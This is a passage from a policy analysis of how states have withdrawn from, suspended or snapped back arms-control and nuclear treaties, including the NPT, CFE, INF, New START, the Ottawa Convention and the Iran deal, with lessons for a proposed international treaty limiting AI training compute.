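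Article X does not forbid a state from leaving the treaty while it is violating it. Withdrawal clauses rarely contain such a condition, and adding one by interpretation, on the principle that no state should profit from its own violation, would take away a right that the text grants. The state would still be responsible for the breach under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention. But violations are hard to prove once inspectors have gone, and North Korea had expelled them before it announced its exit.

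The answers lead to different dates:

| When North Korea left | Argument | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| 11 January 2003 | The 1993 notice had one day left to run | The others got no time to respond |
| January 2003, but in breach of the notice rule | Three months' notice is a promise; breaking it may create a claim for damages without undoing the exit | The rule would not delay a state that ignored it |
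| 10 April 2003 | The January letter was a new notice | North Korea denied that it needed one |
| Never | Its reasons did not satisfy Article X | The treaty gives nobody the power to reject them |

Kirgis thought North Korea might have left at once, in breach of the notice rule. *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003) reports that the prevailing view at the time was that the withdrawal took effect on 10 April, although the treaty's three depositary governments had made no statement on the one-day claim.

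The Security Council did little in those three months. The IAEA's board referred the case to it on 12 February by 31 votes to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. A week later the Council passed the report to experts. It met in private on 9 April, the day before the date usually given for North Korea's withdrawal, and its president said afterwards that members had "expressed their concern". China had blocked a critical statement, Russia also opposed the Council's involvement, and North Korea had warned that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war.

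When NPT members met in Geneva later that month, the chairman avoided a debate about North Korea's status by taking custody of its nameplate. After North Korea's first nuclear test, in October 2006, the Security Council demanded that it retract its "announcement of withdrawal", a phrase that fits whether or not it had left the treaty. Neither the Council nor the depositaries ruled on whether the withdrawal was valid, so Finke's statement that the United Nations does not recognise it as legitimate is too definite.

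### Leaving with the equipment

North Korea received training and a research reactor from the Soviet Union long before it joined the NPT. It later learned to mine uranium and build its own reactors and a plutonium separation plant. Its exit still made other members worry that a state could import technology for peaceful purposes, leave on three months' notice and use that technology to build a bomb.

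Bunn and Timerbaev describe the remedies that governments took to the NPT's 2005 review conference:

- The European Union proposed that everything a member had developed for peaceful purposes should stay under inspection after it left. The state would have to freeze its imported equipment, then dismantle it or return it to the supplier.
- Japan wanted suppliers to write into their contracts a right to demand the return or neutralisation of what they had sold.
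- The United States asked for a prompt Security Council meeting after any notice, though it also insisted that withdrawal was a "sovereign right".
- Russia favoured political measures that did not revise the treaty.

A panel set up by the UN Secretary-General had already suggested that a notice of withdrawal should trigger an immediate check on whether the state was complying with the treaty. This idea is the most useful one for a compute agreement, because inspectors would go in while the state was still obliged to admit them. The 2005 conference ended without any substantive agreement.

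The Security Council took up some of these ideas in Resolution 1887, which it adopted unanimously in September 2009. It undertook to address any notice of withdrawal "without delay", including the reasons given, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It encouraged exporters to reserve a right to have material and equipment returned, and urged them to require that inspections of these goods continue even if the buyer ended its inspection agreement. Exporters could ignore both requests, and any permanent member of the Council could still veto its response to a withdrawal.

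Return clauses cover only what a supplier delivered. A Soviet return clause would not have covered the reactors that North Korea built itself, though the EU's broader principle would have. Enforcing a return clause also requires someone to enter the country and collect the equipment after its government has repudiated the treaty. A return clause for AI chips could cover much more of the important equipment, since most states import their chips, but it could not recover the models a state had already trained or what its engineers had learned.

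### Iran's threats to leave

Israel and the United States attacked Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and Iran's foreign ministry said that month that parliament was preparing a bill to leave the NPT. Lawmakers introduced an urgent bill in March 2026, during a second war. It would declare Iran's exit, repeal the 2015 law implementing its nuclear deal with the major powers, and endorse cooperation on peaceful nuclear technology with friendly states. Tehran Times' *Iranian lawmakers push bill to exit NPT* reports that the bill's backers quoted Article X. One of them, Ebrahim Rezaei, called continued membership "meaningless" because it had not protected the country from attack, but said that Iran still did not seek nuclear weapons.

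Parliament was not sitting when lawmakers submitted the bill to leave the NPT (Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026)). In September lawmakers sent a withdrawal bill to parliament's presiding board (Press TV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026)), and a deputy speaker said that parliament would consider leaving (Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026)). In mid-November a senior member was still describing withdrawal as a "serious national demand" (Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026)). The three-month notice period starts only when Iran notifies the other parties and the Security Council, not when lawmakers submit a bill or give a speech.

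If Iran did give notice, its reasons would fit Article X better than North Korea's did. Attacks on nuclear sites in a member state plainly relate to the treaty's subject, and a government could reasonably call them a danger to its supreme interests. A lawful exit would end Iran's duty under the treaty to accept inspections. ESIL's *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?* observes that Iran would then be in much the same legal position as Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. If members of a compute treaty bombed a suspected data centre, they would likewise give its owner a good reason to leave.

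The members would most naturally agree on a response at a review conference, which they usually hold every five years. They had scheduled the 2026 conference to open in New York on 27 April, a month after the urgent bill. Members make decisions at these conferences by consensus, so Iran, as a member, could block any text that made leaving harder. They had failed to agree on a final document in both 2015 and 2022.

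### The ABM Treaty: the same words and no dispute

The ABM Treaty of 1972 restricted American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles. Its withdrawal clause was almost the same as the NPT's, except that it required six months' notice and did not involve the Security Council. The United States gave notice on 13 December 2001, saying that various states and other groups had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, that some were prepared to use them against the United States, and that several states were developing long-range missiles. President Vladimir Putin called the decision mistaken but acknowledged that the treaty allowed withdrawal in exceptional circumstances. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and work on missile silos in Alaska began two days later.

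The American reasons were not obviously better than North Korea's. Missiles had been spreading for decades, which is hard to call extraordinary, and the terrorists who attacked in September 2001 had used airliners, not missiles. The exit went smoothly for other reasons. The United States gave the full six months' notice, had discussed its plans with Russia for months, and in October 2001 had postponed some tests that might have broken the treaty. Bunn and Timerbaev add that the Moscow Treaty of May 2002, which limited nuclear warheads, was probably part of what the United States gave in return. The withdrawal also ended START II, another nuclear arms treaty, because Russia had made its approval of START II conditional on the ABM Treaty.

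In 1972 the chief American negotiator declared that if the two sides did not agree on fuller limits for offensive weapons within five years, this could jeopardise his country's supreme interests and justify withdrawal. They reached no such agreement in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty. Parties to a compute treaty could make similar declarations when they sign, warning the others which events matter most without obliging anyone to leave.

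### Who can take the United States out of a treaty

The US Constitution requires the consent of two thirds of the Senate to make a treaty but sets out no procedure for ending one. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter gave notice to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, which either side could terminate on a year's notice. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued. A trial judge ruled that Carter needed Congress's approval, but an appeals court reversed that ruling. In *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979) the Supreme Court ordered the lower court to dismiss the case, though no majority agreed on the reason. Four justices thought the question was political and unsuitable for courts. Justice Powell thought the case was premature because Congress as a body had not opposed the president. Only Justice Brennan would have upheld Carter's action, based on the president's power to recognise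 foreign governments.

Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives also sued over the withdrawal from the ABM Treaty. In *Kucinich v. Bush* (2002), a federal judge dismissed their suit because they had suffered no personal injury that entitled them to sue, and because he too considered the question political. Neither case establishes that a president may always withdraw from a treaty alone, but no court stopped either withdrawal.

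Congress has since tried to restrict presidential withdrawals by statute. In 2019 it required 120 days' warning before any withdrawal from the Open Skies Treaty, which let members photograph each other's territory from the air. The Trump administration gave notice in May 2020 without waiting, and the Justice Department called the requirement unconstitutional. A 2023 law forbids a president to leave NATO without the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. China would be wise to assume that any American president could withdraw from a compute treaty without Congress's approval. But if Congress had also written the training limits into domestic law, American companies would have to obey them even after a withdrawal, until Congress changed the law.

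### Is a self-judging clause worth having?

The conditions in Article X may seem worthless if each state judges its own reasons for leaving. North Korea gave reasons that two of the treaty's negotiators found plainly inadequate, and it built nuclear weapons anyway. The same conditions would rule out even fewer reasons in a compute treaty, because new AI systems appear every few months and a government could almost always call one of them an extraordinary event.

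Defenders reply that states would not join without such a clause, and the history supports them. In 1963 American officials wanted a right to withdraw partly because they needed the Senate's consent, and Gromyko wanted one too. Finke similarly argues that governments will probably revise their views of AI's risks and benefits faster than in other fields, and that a government with no acceptable way out is more likely to cheat. This is a good argument for allowing exit, and probably for letting each state make the final decision, but it does not show that the clause restrains states that have already joined.

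The NPT's low number of withdrawals partly reflects undetected cheating, so it is weaker evidence than it looks that the exit clause discourages leaving. The treaty had 188 members by January 2003, and no withdrawal had taken effect in its first 33 years. But India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and Iraq and Libya pursued nuclear weapons in secret as members. As long as it isn't caught, a government that wants the forbidden weapon will find cheating more attractive than leaving.

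The notice procedure mattered more than the conditions for withdrawal. In 1993 the notice period gave the United States three months to negotiate, and North Korea's stated reasons suggested what to offer. North Korea had complained of military threats, and that June the United States promised not to use or threaten force against it. In 2003 the other members had no agreed rule against North Korea reviving its old notice, and the UN Security Council was too divided to use the time it had. A compute treaty could let each state decide whether to withdraw, but require a full new notice period if the withdrawal is interrupted and keep inspectors in place until the last day.

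## Suspending a treaty that has no suspension clause

North Korea tried to suspend its notice of withdrawal, but other governments have suspended treaties themselves. Russia suspended the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) Treaty in 2007 and New START in 2023, the United States suspended the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 2019, and Ukraine suspended the landmine ban in 2025. All four treaties let a member withdraw, but none has a clause on suspension. Each government therefore had to find a legal ground outside the treaty and decide for itself which duties to suspend and for how long.

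### Russia and the CFE Treaty, 2007 to 2023

The CFE Treaty of 1990 limited the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons that NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact could keep in Europe. Members exchanged data on their forces every year and admitted each other's inspectors. The exit clause, Article XIX(2), lets a member withdraw over extraordinary events if it gives at least 150 days' notice and states what the events are (Hollis, 2007, *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation*).

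By 2007 the Warsaw Pact no longer existed and several of its former members had joined NATO. The parties had signed an updated version of the treaty in 1999, but NATO countries would not ratify it until Russia withdrew its forces from Georgia and Moldova. On 13 July 2007 President Putin signed a decree suspending the treaty. Russia followed the procedure for withdrawal, giving 150 days' notice and a list of exceptional circumstances. It would stop providing information and hosting inspections, and it would "not be bound by any limits on conventional arms", according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative* (2007).

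The suspension began on 12 December. The Russian Foreign Ministry (2007) said that day that Russia had no plans for a massive build-up, but that its force levels would depend on other countries' restraint. It wanted, among other things, compensation for NATO's expansion and an end to special limits on Russian forces near the treaty area's northern and southern edges. The treaty could resume "by a decision of the President of the Russian Federation". Hollis suggests that Russia chose suspension partly because its law let the president suspend a treaty in urgent cases but not end one without the legislature.

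No other member had openly challenged Russia's right to suspend when Hollis wrote, nine days after the announcement. Six had done so by May 2008, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the official register of notices. The United States answered that the treaty had no provision for suspension and that customary law did not justify suspending it in the circumstances. Britain and Türkiye reserved the right to treat the suspension as a material breach.

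Russia replied in July 2008 that a state's right to withdraw from a treaty over extraordinary events includes the lesser right to suspend it on the same grounds and with the same notice. Hollis had set out the best case for this view a year earlier, arguing that suspension does less damage than withdrawal because a suspended treaty can resume without new signatures and ratifications. But he also pointed out that the Vienna Convention covers suspension and withdrawal in separate articles, with no suggestion that the right to do one includes the right to do the other.

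Suspension was also at least as hard on the other members as withdrawal would have been. A state that withdraws loses its seat and its claim to other members' data. Russia stopped its reports but kept its seat in the treaty's governing body, the Joint Consultative Group, until March 2015, according to *Russia Completes CFE Treaty Suspension* (2015) by the Arms Control Association, an American research group. The United States, Britain and the Netherlands stopped sending Russia data and accepting its inspections only in November 2011, almost four years after the suspension began. Even then, all three kept performing their duties toward the other members, and the American and British notices expressly listed the numerical limits among those duties. Like a compute limit, these limits could hardly be dropped toward one member alone.

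Russia gave notice of withdrawal on 9 June 2023, citing NATO's enlargement and calling Finland's entry the last straw. It left on 7 November, after a suspension of nearly sixteen years. NATO members then suspended the treaty, most citing a fundamental change of circumstances, namely the invasion of Ukraine and Russia's exit. The United States said it was suspending rather than withdrawing so that the treaty could resume if those circumstances were reversed. By the end of 2025, all 29 remaining members except Armenia, Azerbaijan and Ukraine had announced a suspension.

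With no suspension clause to follow, these governments chose their own notice periods:

| State | Time between notice and suspension |
|---|---|
| Bulgaria | One day, citing special urgency |
| United States, Britain, France | 30 days |
| Norway | 90 days |
| Canada | Three months |
| Germany, Denmark, Iceland | 150 days, as for a withdrawal |
| Poland | None; its notice of 4 June 2024 took effect from 23 May |

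Germany's note also described Russia's actions as events of an "extraordinary character" that had harmed Germany's supreme interests. This argument was close to Russia's in 2008, because Germany used the language and timetable of the withdrawal clause to justify a suspension.

### The INF Treaty: suspension on the first day of the notice

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Article XV(2) let either party withdraw on six months' notice in response to extraordinary events. The United States accused Russia of fielding a prohibited missile, the 9M729, and the White House (2019) said that more than 30 meetings over nearly six years had failed to resolve the dispute. Russia denied the charge. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia's foreign minister claimed that the United States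 had itself been violating the treaty since 1999 by testing drones that resembled banned cruise missiles.

*United States Initiates Withdrawal from Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (2019) sets out the legal steps. On 4 December 2018 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared Russia in material breach and said that the United States would suspend its obligations in sixty days unless Russia complied. On 2 February 2019 it took two actions at once:

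- It suspended all its obligations immediately, on the basis of customary law on material breach.
- It gave six months' notice of withdrawal under Article XV, which Russia could stop by destroying every 9M729 missile and launcher.

Putin also suspended the INF Treaty the same day, promising a "symmetrical" response. The treaty formally remained in force until August, but from February neither government considered itself bound by it.

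This suspension had a better legal basis than Russia's in 2007, because general treaty law recognises material breach as a ground for suspension. If the American accusation was right, the main legal weakness was that the United States gave sixty days' warning instead of the Vienna Convention's three months, though that exact period may not bind a state outside the convention.

The 2019 suspension of the INF Treaty removed the protection that a notice period is supposed to give. In 2001 and 2002 the United States had observed the ABM Treaty's limits for the full six months of notice. In 2019 it claimed the freedom to build banned missiles from the first day, and so did Russia. The notice period then served only as a deadline for Russia to comply. A long notice period in a compute treaty could prove just as useless. A state that accused another of a secret training run could immediately suspend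 the limit and start a run of its own. If the accusation later proved false, the new model would still exist. The treaty could prevent this by requiring an independent finding of breach before any state suspends the limit. It could still let the accuser stop lesser duties, such as sharing data, at once.

German Chancellor Angela Merkel complained that Washington and Moscow had cancelled a treaty "essentially designed for Europe" and left the Europeans sitting there. Many countries would be in the same position under a compute treaty between the United States and China, because they would face the risks from larger training runs with no say in whether the limit continued.

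### New START: the limits without the inspections

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could inspect the other 18 times a year. They also exchanged full data twice a year and told each other when they moved or changed the weapons. By February 2023 they had carried out 328 inspections and sent more than 25,000 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023).

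Inspections had stopped long before Russia suspended the treaty. Russia and the United States agreed in March 2020 to halt them because of COVID-19. The United States declined to renew this pause in June 2022, and on 8 August it asked to inspect a Russian site. The next day Russia declared all its facilities temporarily exempt, arguing that visa and travel restrictions kept its own inspectors out of the United States. The treaty allowed temporary exemptions, but the United States said they were meant for specific problems at specific sites. In November Russia also postponed a meeting of the commission that handled disputes, and later refused to reschedule it.

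Putin announced on 21 February 2023 that Russia was suspending its participation, and stressed that it was not withdrawing. To justify the suspension, the foreign ministry accused the United States of material breach, including of the numerical limits, and said that an American effort to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia had fundamentally changed the circumstances in which the treaty was signed.

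Russia divided its duties as follows:

| Duty | After February 2023 |
|---|---|
| Inspections | Still refused |
| Twice-yearly data | Stopped |
| Notifications about the location and status of weapons | Stopped |
| Notifications of ballistic missile launches | Russia said they would continue |
| Limits on warheads, missiles and bombers | Russia said it would keep them until the treaty expired |

The United States called Russia's suspension of New START "legally invalid", so it considered Russia still bound by the treaty and every missed report a further breach. It responded with countermeasures rather than a suspension of its own. Countermeasures are acts that would be unlawful if the other side had not broken its obligations first. They must be proportionate and reversible, and must aim to bring the other side back into compliance. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response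 to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four. On 30 March the United States began withholding its data, and on 1 June it stopped most notifications, revoked Russian inspectors' visas and began withholding flight data from missile tests. It continued to observe the treaty's limits.

Legally, a countermeasure leaves the duty in place, while a suspension removes it. But the practical results were much the same, since by June 2023 neither government was inspecting the other or sending it the required data. The United States published its overall totals in May, but these were a small part of what it had withheld. It also kept announcing missile launches, because a separate 1988 agreement required it to. Parties to a compute treaty could likewise protect their channel for reporting dangerous incidents by putting it in a separate agreement.

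A writer for Lawfare, an American legal publication, argues that Russia kept the limits because it wanted leverage. By staying in the treaty and making full compliance depend on American concessions, Russia could press the United States to change its policy on Ukraine. It would have had less to offer if it had withdrawn.

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The two governments had already used its only permitted extension, of five years, in 2021. Russia suspended its participation for nearly three of those years, during which the treaty's term kept running. A compute treaty with a fixed term would need to say whether time spent in suspension counts toward that term. If it does, a state that dislikes the limits but fears being blamed for withdrawing can suspend its participation until the treaty expires.

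No treaty had replaced New START by the week of the Shenzhen summit in November 2026, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Russia had offered to keep observing New START's limits for a time, but the United States wanted a new agreement that included China, and China refused to join such talks (Africanews' *US, Russia Seek New Arms Talks as Last Nuclear Pact Expires* (2026)). Russia also wanted Britain and France included (Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026)). In February, Washington and Moscow agreed to restore contacts between their militaries and to start talks soon. In November, The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use* (2026) relayed a report that all three governments were discussing a commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, which would not cap the number of weapons.

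### Why a promise to keep the limit is not enough

In its last declaration before the suspension, dated 1 September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit, and 540 deployed missiles and bombers, well below the limit of 700. After inspections ended, satellite images could still show how many silos and submarines Russia had, but not how many warheads each missile carried. Many missiles can carry more warheads than they normally do, so Russia could have exceeded the warhead limit without building anything visible from space.

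Before the suspension, the State Department had warned that the lack of inspections threatened its ability to verify the warhead limit (Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*). It also said that it "cannot certify" Russia's compliance with the treaty (Arms Control Association). This reflected missing evidence and did not mean that Russia had too many warheads. Russia may well have kept its promise. But other governments cannot tell from outside whether a government is keeping such a promise, so it gives them little reason to change their plans.

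The problem would be worse for training compute because information about it goes out of date faster. Take again a state with 10,000 H100 chips and a limit of 10^25 FLOP per training run. At 40 percent of peak, the chips perform about 3.5 × 10^23 operations a day. If inspectors confirm on Monday that no prohibited run has taken place and then have to leave, the largest run the state could have completed since their visit grows like this:

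| Time since the last inspection | Largest possible run | Multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 10^25 FLOP | 1 |
| 90 days | 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 |
| Length of the New START suspension (1,073 days) | 3.7 × 10^26 FLOP | 37 |

This assumes that the state acquires no more chips. Outsiders might notice a new data centre or a rise in power use, but not a change in what the existing chips are doing. The other parties would know roughly how much the state could have trained, but would have to rely on the state's own account of what it actually trained.

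If a state suspended inspections, the other parties would have few good responses. The obvious countermeasure is to withhold their own data, as the United States did, but then neither side can check the other's compliance. Exceeding the limit themselves would be hard to call reversible. Finke assumes that no party could switch off another's chips. If so, the others could only press the state to readmit inspectors or prepare for the possibility that it was cheating. A compute treaty should therefore treat the limit and its verification as one duty, so that a party cannot suspend inspections and still claim to be observing the limit.

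### Ukraine and the landmine ban

The Ottawa Convention of 1997 bans anti-personnel mines. Its members promise in Article 1 "never under any circumstances" to use, make or keep them. Article 20 lets a member withdraw on six months' notice, but if the state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over (JURIST's *Ukraine condemned for withdrawing from mine ban treaty* (2025)).

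Ukraine, a member since 2006, was fighting Russia, which had never joined and used mines on a large scale. Withdrawal would have released Ukraine from the treaty only after the war. President Zelensky still signed a decree on withdrawal on 29 June 2025, but parliament then voted to suspend participation. Bereziuk reports in *Ukraine will suspend participation in the Convention* that 299 members of parliament supported the suspension, which was to last until Russia's armed aggression had completely stopped.

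The official notice, in the United Nations' *C.N.385.2025.TREATIES-XXVI.5 (Depositary Notification)* (2025), is a single sentence saying that Ukraine has decided "in accordance with" the Vienna Convention to suspend the treaty as of 17 July, a day before the notice took effect at the UN. It cites no article of the convention and gives no reason or end date. The draft law behind the notice explained more, as Human Rights Watch's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) notes, but the other members received only the notice.

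Ukraine argued that circumstances had fundamentally changed. Its foreign ministry said that nobody could have foreseen the present situation when Ukraine signed and ratified the convention, and that the ban now limited its right to defend itself (RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine on dropping mine restrictions*). Ukraine could not cite a Russian breach as grounds, because Russia was not a party to the convention.

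Norwegian People's Aid's *Ukraine remains bound by its obligations under the Anti-personnel Mine Ban Convention* replies that the wording of Article 1 allows no exceptions and that Article 20 was meant to stop members from escaping their duties in wartime. The second point is more damaging to the case for suspension, because the negotiators clearly foresaw that a member at war might want to leave and decided that such a member would have to wait. That holds even though Ukraine may not have foreseen this particular invasion. If a state could get the same release by calling it a suspension, the wartime rule in Article 20 would have no effect.

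Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among the members that formally objected. At their annual meeting in December 2025, after difficult negotiations, the members adopted a report stating that the convention "does not allow the suspension of its operation" (Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm*). They confirmed that Ukraine was still bound and asked it to keep working with them. This was a clearer collective answer than Russia had received in 2007, but Ukraine did not resume its duties. In October, the Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (2025) had found no information that Ukraine had used anti-personnel mines since the suspension.

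Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland also wanted to be free to use mines against a Russian invasion. They were at peace, so they could withdraw in the ordinary way, with six months' notice. Practice Source's *Ukraine and the Future of the Ottawa Convention* contrasts this with Ukraine's wish for a more immediate release. Many members regretted the withdrawals and urged the five to reconsider, but the December report rejected only Ukraine's suspension.

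Article 20 gave these five countries a reason to leave early, because waiting until they were attacked would have been too late. A compute treaty that barred withdrawal during an international crisis would create a similar incentive. It would hold members to the limit when they were most tempted to exceed it, but governments that saw a crisis coming would try to withdraw before it began.

### What silence leaves open

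The four treaties' silence about suspension left their members to argue over four questions.

Most governments that responded in 2007 to Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty thought that a treaty's silence did not permit suspension unless general treaty law supplied a ground, such as breach or changed circumstances. The members of the landmine ban went further in 2025 and ruled out suspension without mentioning any exception. Norway and Belgium objected to Ukraine's suspension of the ban less than two years after they had suspended the CFE Treaty over changed circumstances. A difference between the treaties helps reconcile these positions. The CFE Treaty balanced one side's forces against the other's, so its limits lost much of their value when Russia left, whereas a mine ban protects civilians even if the enemy uses mines.

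A compute limit could either allow or rule out suspension, depending on whether its members mainly fear one another or the technology. Members who fear one another will expect to be released when a rival stops complying. Members who fear the technology could expressly forbid suspension, using the landmine ban's phrase "never under any circumstances". If the treaty doesn't mention suspension, each government could choose whichever reading suits it at the time.

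**Which duties continue?** When Russia suspended the CFE Treaty in 2007, it dropped both the limits and the inspections, but when it suspended New START in 2023, it said it would keep the limits. Even a valid suspension leaves a duty not to obstruct the treaty's resumption, and Hollis asks whether this duty would have stopped Russia from building above the CFE limits. The negotiating history suggests that it might. An early draft barred acts that would make resumption impossible, and the drafters of the final wording thought it also covered acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose. But if a suspending state must still observe the central limit, it is unclear what the suspension releases it from. A compute treaty could settle this by listing the duties that a party may suspend, such as paying its dues or attending meetings.

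None of the four notices set a maximum length for the suspension. The American suspension of the INF Treaty was the shortest because a withdrawal was already under way. Russia's suspension of the CFE Treaty lasted longer than many treaties do, and throughout it the other members had to keep planning for Russia either to return or to stay out.

In every case, the suspending government would have decided when the suspension was over. Putin could have resumed the CFE Treaty by decree, and the United States would have judged whether Russia had destroyed its missiles. Ukraine's test is that aggression has completely stopped, but people could disagree for years about whether a ceasefire meets it. A compute treaty would raise harder questions, such as whether a rival had deleted a prohibited model. The treaty could let a suspension lapse after, say, sixty days unless a body of its members voted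 to extend it, which resembles snapback.

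## Automatic return of restrictions: the Iran nuclear deal

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six major powers contained the best-known snapback clause. Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme, and the UN Security Council lifted the sanctions it had imposed between 2006 and 2010. If a participant complained that Iran was breaking the deal, the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used the clause in 2025. They say the sanctions returned on schedule, but Russia and China deny that they returned at all.

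### From complaint to sanctions

The participants in the deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), were Iran, Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union. Iran promised, among other things, to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67 percent for fifteen years. Weapons need about 90 percent. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)* endorsed the deal and provided for lifting the sanctions. Under the two texts together, a complaint goes through these steps:

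1. A participant refers the issue to the Joint Commission, on which all the participants sit. The commission has 15 days to resolve it.
2. Foreign ministers may then take another 15 days. Alongside or instead, a three-member advisory board may give a non-binding opinion.
3. The commission considers that opinion for up to five days.
4. If the complaining participant is still dissatisfied, it may stop performing its own commitments "in whole or in part", notify the Security Council of "significant non-performance", or do both.
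5. The Council has thirty days to vote on a draft resolution that would continue the relief. If no member submits a draft within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
6. If no such resolution passes, the old sanctions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day, unless the Council decides otherwise. The complaining state can stop the process before then by reporting that the two sides have settled the issue.

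The whole procedure takes 65 days if nobody extends a deadline.

Normally, Russia or China could have protected Iran by vetoing sanctions. Under the deal, the Council would instead vote on continuing sanctions relief, so the governments that opposed sanctions would need nine votes and no veto. Britain, France or the United States could each end the relief alone, while a Russian veto would only help bring the sanctions back. The sanctions would return "unless the Security Council decides otherwise", but such a decision could also be vetoed. Germany had no veto, but any seven members could keep a draft from reaching nine votes. This procedure made lifting the sanctions much less risky for Western governments, since they would not need Russian or Chinese consent to restore them.

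Iran could complain too, but the Council stage could only bring back sanctions on Iran itself, so Iran's practical remedy was to stop complying. The snapback also restored every provision of six earlier resolutions, so a participant could not use it to restore a single sanction in response to a small breach. Iran had stated in the text of the deal that it would treat any return of sanctions as grounds to stop complying, so a participant that triggered the snapback would probably end what remained of the deal. A compute treaty could avoid this by letting a limit return in stages.

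Resolution 2231 also contained a default rule that favoured trade with Iran. If the Joint Commission recommended a sale of nuclear-related equipment, the sale counted as approved unless the Council adopted a resolution rejecting it within five working days. Any permanent member could veto that resolution and let the sale proceed.

### The American exit and Iran's response

The main text of the deal had no withdrawal clause. It described the commitments as "voluntary measures", and the United States treated the deal as a political commitment, which President Barack Obama could make without the Senate's consent. Because the deal was not a treaty, it was not covered by the Vienna Convention's rule that a country must give twelve months' notice before leaving a treaty that has no exit clause. When President Trump ended American participation on 8 May 2018 and reimposed national sanctions, the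 other participants had no notice period in which to persuade him to stay.

Resolution 2231 was binding on UN members where the Council used the word "decides", as it did for the snapback. The Council only "calls upon" states to support the deal itself, which is weaker. The United States therefore had a stronger legal duty to respect the procedure for restoring UN sanctions than to keep its own promises under the deal. A political agreement on compute between the United States and China would be similarly quick to conclude and to abandon. The two governments could still include a notice period, but breaking it would have political rather than legal consequences.

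Iran announced in May 2019 that it would stop meeting some of its commitments, and it reduced its compliance further in stages. It relied on paragraph 36 of the deal, which contains the complaint procedure, and on paragraph 26, which records Iran's statement that it would treat renewed American sanctions as grounds to stop performing in whole or in part. Britain, France and Germany (E3, 2025) replied that the Joint Commission's coordinator had recognised only one Iranian use of the complaint procedure, in July 2020, more than a year after the reductions began. Iran had a real grievance, since it had accepted the limits in return for economic benefits that the United States was now taking away, but paragraph 26 does not record that the other parties accepted Iran's statement.

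Neither paragraph limited how far Iran could exceed the deal's caps. In November 2019 inspectors reported enrichment to 4.5 percent, slightly above the cap. By May 2025 Iran was enriching to 60 percent, and the E3 put its stockpile at more than forty times the agreed limit. A compute treaty that let an injured party stop complying "in part" would need to limit how far that party could exceed the compute cap. Otherwise, a dispute over a late report could end in a training run at many times the cap.

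### Who counts as a participant?

In August 2020, more than two years after leaving the deal, the United States tried to trigger the snapback. It relied on paragraph 10 of Resolution 2231, which lists the United States by name among the "JCPOA participants". The resolution has no provision for removing a state from that list if it leaves the deal. According to *Iran* (2025), an analysis by the research group Security Council Report, other Council members widely dismissed the attempt because the United States was no longer a participant.

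The American argument had some support in the wording, but it would have let a state abandon its own commitments and still enforce Iran's. The other members' reading fits the procedure better, because the procedure starts with a complaint to a commission on which the United States no longer sat. A sentence stating when a departing member loses the right to trigger a snapback could have prevented the dispute. A compute treaty could end that right either when a party gives notice of withdrawal or when the notice period ends. The second option suits a treaty whose limits bind the departing state throughout the notice period.

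Iran used a broader version of the argument against the Europeans in 2025. Its foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote that the Europeans, who had never left the deal, had forfeited their status as participants by violating it. If an alleged violation were enough to remove a participant's rights, an accused state could block almost any complaint by making an accusation of its own. The independent finding of breach that should precede a suspension would also prevent this.

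### A deadline that forced a decision

The snapback was due to expire on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect. On that date, all the provisions of Resolution 2231 would end and the Council would drop the Iranian nuclear issue from its agenda, unless the sanctions had already returned. The enrichment cap was to run until January 2031, so the threat of automatic UN sanctions would have lapsed more than five years before one of the main limits it was meant to enforce.

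On 8 August 2025 the E3 gave Iran until the end of the month to reach a diplomatic solution or accept a limited extension of the resolution. The extension would have kept the snapback available during further talks. In return, the E3 wanted Iran to resume negotiations with the United States, readmit inspectors and account for its highly enriched uranium. Iran had stopped cooperating with the IAEA after the Israeli and American attacks in June.

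The Council's thirty-day stage had to finish before 18 October, so the last practical day to submit a notification was in mid-September. Security Council Report attributes the earlier date to Russia's turn in the Council's rotating presidency, which would begin in October.

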